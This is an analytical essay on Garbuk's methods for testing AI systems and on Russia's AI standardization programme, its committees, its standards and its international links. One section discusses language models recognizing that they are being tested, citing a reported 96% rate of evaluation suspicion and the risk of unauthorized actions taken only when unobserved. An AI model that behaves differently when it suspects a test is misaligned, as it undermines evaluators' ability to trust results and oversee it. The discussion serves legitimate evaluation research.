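In March 2025 Garbuk presented a report on managing the quality of AI-based information systems to a working group of the Russian Institute of Standardization. He said its principles would make it possible to get representative estimates of quality and to decide objectively whether a system was fit for its purpose in given operating conditions. They would also help developers choose what to improve when a system fell short.

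To decide, the buyer needs to know the uncertainty as well as the result. If the hospital requires an error rate below 0.1%, it could accept the program after 3,000 trials without an error. After 1,000 such trials it could not, because the upper limit on the error rate would still be about 0.3%. The hospital also has to specify the conditions for which it accepts the program. If the test used only images from fixed machines, it would be sensible to approve the program for those and have a human read bedside images.

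Large samples soon become expensive. A tester would need about three million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a system fails less than once in a million trials. According to the institute, members of the working group rated Garbuk's results highly, partly because they would make representative estimates for certification less laborious to get and more accurate. The institute gave no figures for either improvement. It also takes part in the standardization programme that draws on Garbuk's results, so its praise isn't an independent assessment.

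### Models that recognize a test

All these methods assume that a system behaves in use as it did under test. This is reasonable for an ordinary image classifier, because the same picture produces the same answer in a laboratory and in a hospital. It is less safe for large language models, which can infer from a task's content that they may be under test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as its developers intend.

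The figure doesn't prove that the model behaved better because it suspected a test, and it doesn't show how often the model suspects one during ordinary work. If it were equally suspicious there, the test would still represent real use in this respect. The test represents real use less well if the model suspects a test more often when there is one and then behaves differently. Being tested then becomes one of the conditions that affect the result, and the only one a tester can't simply vary.

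If a model suspected a test in 96% of 3,000 trials, only 120 trials would remain in which it did not. If it had no failures in those 120, the earlier arithmetic would give an upper limit of about 2.5% on its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test, instead of the 0.1% for all 3,000 trials. Even this assumes that the 120 are representative and that a model which doesn't mention a suspicion has none.

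The objection is more serious for Garbuk's safety condition than for functionality. There is little obvious reason why a model would read X-rays worse after passing a test, but it might well take an unauthorized action that it would avoid under observation. The same problem affects the human side of Garbuk's comparison, though less severely, because radiologists who know they are being tested will probably take extra care.

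Testers can disguise a test as ordinary work, though a capable model may recognise it as a test. They can also study how the model reaches its decisions, which would mean relying more on the approach that Garbuk passed over when he chose to test results.

Garbuk has no known published answer to this objection. The abstracts of his papers on trust, security and measurement don't mention large language models or systems that can tell when they are being tested. His 2019 slides list "risks of loss of control" last among six examples of AI risk, without explaining who might lose control of what. He comes closest to an answer in his work with Sharova, where they criticize existing methods for ignoring how a system's characteristics change. That work is about computer vision, but repeated measurement during use could also catch a language model that behaves worse after release, as long as someone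 checks what the model actually does.

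## The Russian standards programme and its international side

Garbuk's test methods protect patients and passengers only if developers and buyers use them, and he uses standards to get them to do so. In the title of a two-page 2023 conference paper, he describes standardization as a mechanism for removing risks in creating and using AI (*Стандартизация как механизм устранения рисков при создании и применении систем искусственного интеллекта*).

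### Standards as a way to remove risks

Garbuk's 2019 slides give the clearest version of the reasoning. Organisations restricted the use of AI systems in critical work because the systems had no guaranteed quality, people could not follow how they reached their results, and attackers could fool them with specially made inputs. A bad system can hurt people, but people also miss out on the benefits of a good one if hospitals are afraid to buy it. A shared test reduces both problems if it can distinguish good systems from bad ones.

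"Removing" is too strong a word, because a test reduces risk only when someone acts on the result, for example when a hospital rejects the program or the developer fixes it.

In his 2024 slides for Moscow State University, Andrey Ignatyev, Garbuk's colleague at HSE, sorted the threats from failures of functional correctness by who would suffer and therefore have a reason to act. Threats to life, health and the environment affect both the people who build or use a system and society at large. Leaks of personal data and breaches of ethical norms affect outsiders. Uncertain quality that endangers nobody directly affects only buyers, developers and suppliers.

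A voluntary standard works best when buyer and seller both gain from an agreed test, as do a farmer who buys weed-recognition software and the company that sells it. But a shop whose cameras leak customers' faces may see little reason to pay for such a test, since the customers bear the harm. Garbuk's case for standards is therefore weakest where the people harmed have no say in the purchase, and the pressure has to come from a law or regulator.

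The advantage of a standard over a law is mostly practical. Parliament can require diagnostic software to be safe, but it is poorly equipped to decide how many X-rays a tester needs and from which machines. A technical committee can settle such details and revise them without a new law, and the law can then refer to the standard. The Russian government wants both standards and laws. Ershova reported that Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said in February 2026 that the government had identified five to seven areas in which AI needed legislation.

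### How the committee grew

TC 164 started in 2019 with five working groups: basic standards, big data, quality, applied technologies and education. Garbuk's slides for the first meeting proposed creating subcommittees by 2021, including ones for medicine, transport, education and security. According to Hohlov, the big data group grew from 15 organisations and 32 experts in September 2019 to 37 organisations and 77 experts a year later, when it became the data subcommittee.

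In March 2022 the committee closed the other four groups and kept three subcommittees, on healthcare, data and transport, according to the Institute of the Information Society. One of the closed groups covered quality, the subject closest to Garbuk's research. Quality remained a section of the standardization programme, so work on it continued in some form. Security, which Garbuk had listed in 2019, did not get a subcommittee.

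At the same meeting, a representative of the company National Technologies proposed that the committee have a procedure for considering membership applications and that it send its members the voting records on draft standards. The second proposal suggests that members did not routinely see how others had voted. The outcome of the proposals is unknown.

By the end of 2022 the committee had 63 member organisations. Russia then had 68 AI standards, according to the Institute of the Information Society, including 40 newly approved ones (26 full national standards and 14 preliminary ones). The total was 76 in March 2024, according to Ignatyev's slides, and about 150 by June 2025, according to TASS's *Russia among world leaders in standardization of AI technologies*.

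If these counts cover the same kinds of document, the total grew by only eight in fifteen months and then roughly doubled in the next fifteen. *Искусственный интеллект в моделировании бизнес-процессов для информационно-управляющих систем* (Skorniakova, 2025) gives yearly figures from Rosstandart's website that fit this pattern, with two standards in 2019 and 61 in 2024. Skorniakova calls the growth exponential, but 2024 was the last year of the state's first AI standards programme, so a deadline may explain much of the jump.

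Her total of more than 150 standards in force on 13 October 2025 is the latest dated count available. The number should be higher now, since Rosstandart has approved more AI standards in 2026.

### Who pays and who sets the schedule

The first programme covered 2021 to 2024 and had thirteen sections, including data, information security, quality, road transport, education and construction. Garbuk helped to shape it. In 2021 he and Anton Shalaev, now the head of Rosstandart, published an article on the planned structure of Russian AI standards, *Перспективная структура национальных стандартов в области искусственного интеллекта*. In April that year HSE and Standartinform, the state standardization institute, agreed to work together on the programme and on reviewing drafts from SC 42, the international AI subcommittee, according to RST's *Standartinform-HSE* (2021).

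The federal budget paid for 46 of the 54 drafts that organisations prepared in 2022. The developers of the other eight, who included Yandex, the Russian search company, paid for the work themselves. All this work was part of a federal project on AI, whose official plan, *Паспорт федерального проекта «Искусственный интеллект»*, dates from August 2020. In his 2019 slides, Garbuk named Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, as the lead organisation for that project.

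The federal budget paid for 85% of the drafts, so the number of standards mainly reflects how many the state ordered. Industry may want them too, but the eight drafts that organisations paid for themselves are better evidence of industry demand than the total.

A second programme runs to 2030. Институт стандартизации (2025), the same state institute under its present name, reported that the programme drew on Garbuk's research on quality management. Members of the institute's working group also thought the research would shorten the average time it takes to develop a standard and introduce it in industry. AI is still a small part of the state's work on information technology. According to slides by Shuvalova of Rosstandart, there are more than 2,000 information technology standards, and over 500 more are in the plan for 2025.

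### What the standards require

In March 2024 the standards for particular sectors included 11 for clinical medicine, 10 for education, 8 for transport and 7 for satellite imagery. The satellite standards are linked to Garbuk's earlier work. In 2019 his committee planned standards for measuring how well software recognises objects in aerial and space images. One of the two proposed developers was the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which was then building the Advanced Research Foundation's software for finding weapons in such images. A method of counting missed objects works for military objects as well as civilian ones, so the armed forces could use these standards, though there is no evidence that they do.

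A hospital that wants to buy diagnostic software could use several of the committee's documents in turn. GOST R 71752-2024, in force since January 2025, sets out the structure and content of the technical specification, in which a customer states what it needs. It also recommends which requirements for the results to include. Unless the hospital sets such requirements before delivery, it has little to hold the supplier to.

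The hospital also needs to know what the supplier is offering. The Institute of the Information Society's *National standard GOST R 72515-2026, prepared by Volgograd State University and IIS* (2026) announced a transparency standard that took effect in May. The standard classifies information about an AI system by whether it concerns the context of use, the system, the model or the data sets. In the data set information, a supplier could disclose that all its training images came from fixed X-ray machines, which would warn a hospital that uses portable ones. But the standard only classifies the information, so the hospital still has to insist that the supplier provide it.

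Moscow's centre for diagnostics and telemedicine wrote a draft standard on ethics for medical AI, which Ignatyev presented in 2024. It requires medical specialists to take part in developing systems intended for them. An inspector can easily check whether they did, but a program that radiologists helped to design can still miss tumours.

In 2022 Russian organisations drafted 22 standards that came with their own test data, nearly half of all the drafts funded from the federal budget. If every supplier of a medical program runs it on the same test images, for example, a hospital can compare the results directly. But a developer who obtains the images can train on them, and the score then no longer predicts how well the program will work on new patients.

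Even a secret test set goes out of date when equipment or imaging conditions change, as Sharova and Garbuk stress. A committee that issues test data therefore has to keep replacing it, which is probably more expensive than revising a written standard.

The preliminary standard PNST 836-2023 describes the risk factors, methods and processes involved when AI forms part of a safety function, such as a train's emergency brake. Its trial period ends on 1 January 2027, so Rosstandart must soon decide what to do with it.

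Some recent standards set requirements for products themselves, although Shalaev said that Russia standardizes tests and not the technology. In June 2026 Rosstandart approved a standard for toys that use AI. According to the legal news agency RAPSI, it sets requirements for protecting a child's personal data and emotional well-being and for controlling the toy's connections to outside services.

A draft from Novosibirsk State University is even further from Garbuk's approach. It would assess how AI in a "smart city" affects people's health, abilities and moral principles. According to the technology site www1.ru, residents, officials, investors, experts and the developers answer a questionnaire on a ten-point scale, and the assessor adds up the scores for risks and benefits separately. The draft covers harms that an error rate would miss, but adding up the scores can obscure a severe risk.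 If there were ten risk questions, a project that scored 1 on nine of them and 10 on the last would total 19, and would look slightly safer than a project that scored 2 on all ten and totalled 20.

### Russia in SC 42

When Garbuk addressed TC 164's first meeting in August 2019, SC 42 had met in Beijing, Sunnyvale and Dublin. His slides listed 52 Russian experts who could join SC 42's projects. In them he also raised the idea of holding an SC 42 meeting in Russia, with question marks beside the first free date, April 2021. None of SC 42's working groups had a Russian head; the heads came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan, China, Germany and South Korea.

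Russian experts took part mainly as contributors. In slides from 2020, Hohlov mentions work on an international standard for managing big data analysis, another on the security and privacy of big data, and a new series on data quality. He does not credit Russia with proposing any of these. The data quality series has since appeared, and Skorniakova describes it as a set of measures for judging whether data suit a particular machine-learning task.

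In 2022 Russian experts took part in developing 23 draft international standards in SC 42. This is wide coverage for a subcommittee that had 31 standards in development in March 2024, but their contributions could have ranged from writing a chapter to sending in a few comments. The experts were listed as coming from Moscow State University, the Institute of the Information Society, two other universities and an institute of philosophy and law in the Urals, with none from HSE.

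Garbuk's own role in SC 42 seems to have been organisational. He chaired the committee that forms Russia's position, but there is no public evidence that he proposed or edited an international text.

Three finished SC 42 texts became Russian national standards that took effect in January 2025: GOST R 71476-2024, GOST R 71539-2024 and GOST R 71540-2024. Two more followed in May 2026.

| International text | Subject | Russian standard | In force |
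|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | Concepts and terms | GOST R 71476-2024 | 1 Jan 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 5338:2023 | Life cycle of an AI system | GOST R 71539-2024 | 1 Jan 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 5392:2024 | Knowledge engineering | GOST R 71540-2024 | 1 Jan 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Impact assessment | GOST R 72514-2026 | 1 May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | Transparency | GOST R 72515-2026 | 1 May 2026 |

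The international vocabulary took more than two years to get a Russian version, while the latest texts took less than a year and a half. Awkwardly, Russia's own classification of AI systems, GOST R 59277-2020, took effect in March 2021, almost four years before the Russian version of the vocabulary.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did not end this work. Two years later, Ignatyev still described TC 164 as Russia's permanent national body for SC 42 and was following the subcommittee's ballots. He also proposed that Russia strengthen its "authority and positions" in international standards. It is harder to tell whether other countries' experts now give Russian proposals less weight, because counts of drafts and translations don't measure influence.

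In August 2026 Rosstandart proposed a new standard on the use of AI in metrology at an ISO subcommittee meeting, according to the news agency Prime. Rossiyskaya Gazeta called it an "interstate" standard, the Russian term for one shared by former Soviet states, and reported preliminary support from standards bodies in the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. If it is meant to be an ISO standard, it will need votes from countries well outside these groups.

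Garbuk had written on the subject three years earlier. Garbuk (2023) proposed using machine learning to compensate for random errors in measuring instruments, and argued that standards for testing such instruments would help developers to produce good algorithms. A simple model shows why testing matters here. An instrument's reading *r* is the true value *x* plus an error that depends on conditions *c*, such as temperature, plus pure noise *e*:

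*r* = *x* + *f*(*c*) + *e*

An algorithm can learn *f* from examples and subtract it, but it can't predict *e*. Its estimate of *f* is also reliable only for conditions like those in its training data. A correction learned between 0 and 40 °C could make a pressure gauge's reading worse at −30 °C. A test standard would therefore have to specify the range of conditions as well as the permitted error.

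### India and the former Soviet states

TC 164 has also looked for partners outside SC 42. In 2023 it signed a memorandum with the software association RUSSOFT and the Chamber for Indo Russo Technology Collaboration. The three then published white papers on conformity assessment for AI in healthcare and agriculture. According to HSE University, the papers set out shared goals, list the tasks AI performs in the two sectors and the products on sale in each country, and review the relevant standards and approaches to ethics.

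The partners next planned a pilot project to develop quality measures and requirements, including comparison with a human operator, and to turn them into common documents for both countries. After that, they wanted to set up a joint testing laboratory and campaign to bring their methods to ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union. They were to present first results to the heads of the BRICS standards bodies in summer 2024. It is unclear whether the pilot or the laboratory went ahead.

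The plan is sensible in that a common method would spare a company from proving the same thing twice, provided that each country used its own data. Software's success at recognising weeds in Russian wheat is little evidence that it would work on Indian rice. The plan's weak point is its Indian partner, a chamber that promotes technology business. Common standards would need the agreement of the Bureau of Indian Standards, the national standards body, which did not sign the memorandum.

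Russia can bring its standards to its neighbours more directly through ITC 566, the committee for the Commonwealth of Independent States that Garbuk also chaired in December 2025. With the same person chairing this committee and the Russian one, a Russian text can fairly easily become a proposal for the wider group. It is not known how many of the AI standards Belarus planned for 2026 began in Russia.

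### Is Russia a leader, and does anyone use the standards?

In June 2025 Shalaev told TASS that Russia was "among the world leaders" in AI standards. He said other countries had standardized the technologies themselves, while Russia had concentrated on testing and evaluating them for specific uses.

That contrast is exaggerated. Garbuk's 2019 slides had described American sector-specific standards as a way to compare AI systems with one another and with a set threshold, including human performance. This is almost exactly the approach Shalaev presented as Russia's own. SC 42 was also working on methods to assess the robustness of neural networks before TC 164 first met.

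The number of standards is better support for the claim. In March 2024 Russia had 76 standards, while SC 42 had published 25. But an international standard can serve dozens of countries, and some of the Russian standards are translations of SC 42's. Russia may well be among the leaders in the number of national standards for testing AI in particular jobs, but this does not show that it leads in influence abroad. Shalaev is also not a neutral judge, because his agency approves the standards.

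A standard reduces risk only if people apply it, so use matters more than either number. One of the better signs of use is an article in the October 2026 issue of *Стандарты и качество*, a Russian journal on standards and quality. *Приемка корпоративного ИИ-поиска* (Belov, Kocharian, Samoilov and colleagues, 2026) deals with a company deciding whether to accept an AI search tool for its internal documents. The company must check that the answers are correct and that the tool respects access rights, since a correct answer about a manager's salary is still a failure if it goes to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. The company must also decide which errors are acceptable and whether it has tested enough. The article offers a record with eight fields for each acceptance criterion and links the fields to provisions in four Russian standards.

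This shows that specialists find the standards relevant to a recent kind of product, which partly answers the complaint of Krylov, the consultant who thought the medical drafts fitted only older kinds of AI. But the article proposes a procedure and does not record purchases, and a specialist can design a form first and link it to a standard afterwards.

Companies have also helped write standards. Yuri Minkin of Cognitive Pilot, which develops AI for driverless vehicles, told Shpunt that the firm had worked with HSE to develop Russia's first AI standard for agriculture, and that standards make products safer and more trusted. Vesti reported that an association whose members include Yandex, Sber and VK spent more than a year on a preliminary standard for synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones without describing real people. This work suggests that the companies expect to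 use the standards, but they may be writing down what they already do, in which case the standards change little for them and mainly put pressure on their competitors.

Stronger evidence would be counts of the tenders that cite a standard, the certificates issued and, above all, the systems that failed, but no such figures are available for the programme as a whole. Officials are still asking for more standards. In February 2026 Andrey Vorobyov, the governor of the Moscow region, told a State Council commission that Russia needed industry standards for the maturity of AI and, for each field, a register of effective products that organisations would have to adopt. If entry to the register depended on passing a GOST R test, suppliers would have a strong reason to use the standards, but a flawed test would do far more damage than it can while the standards are voluntary.
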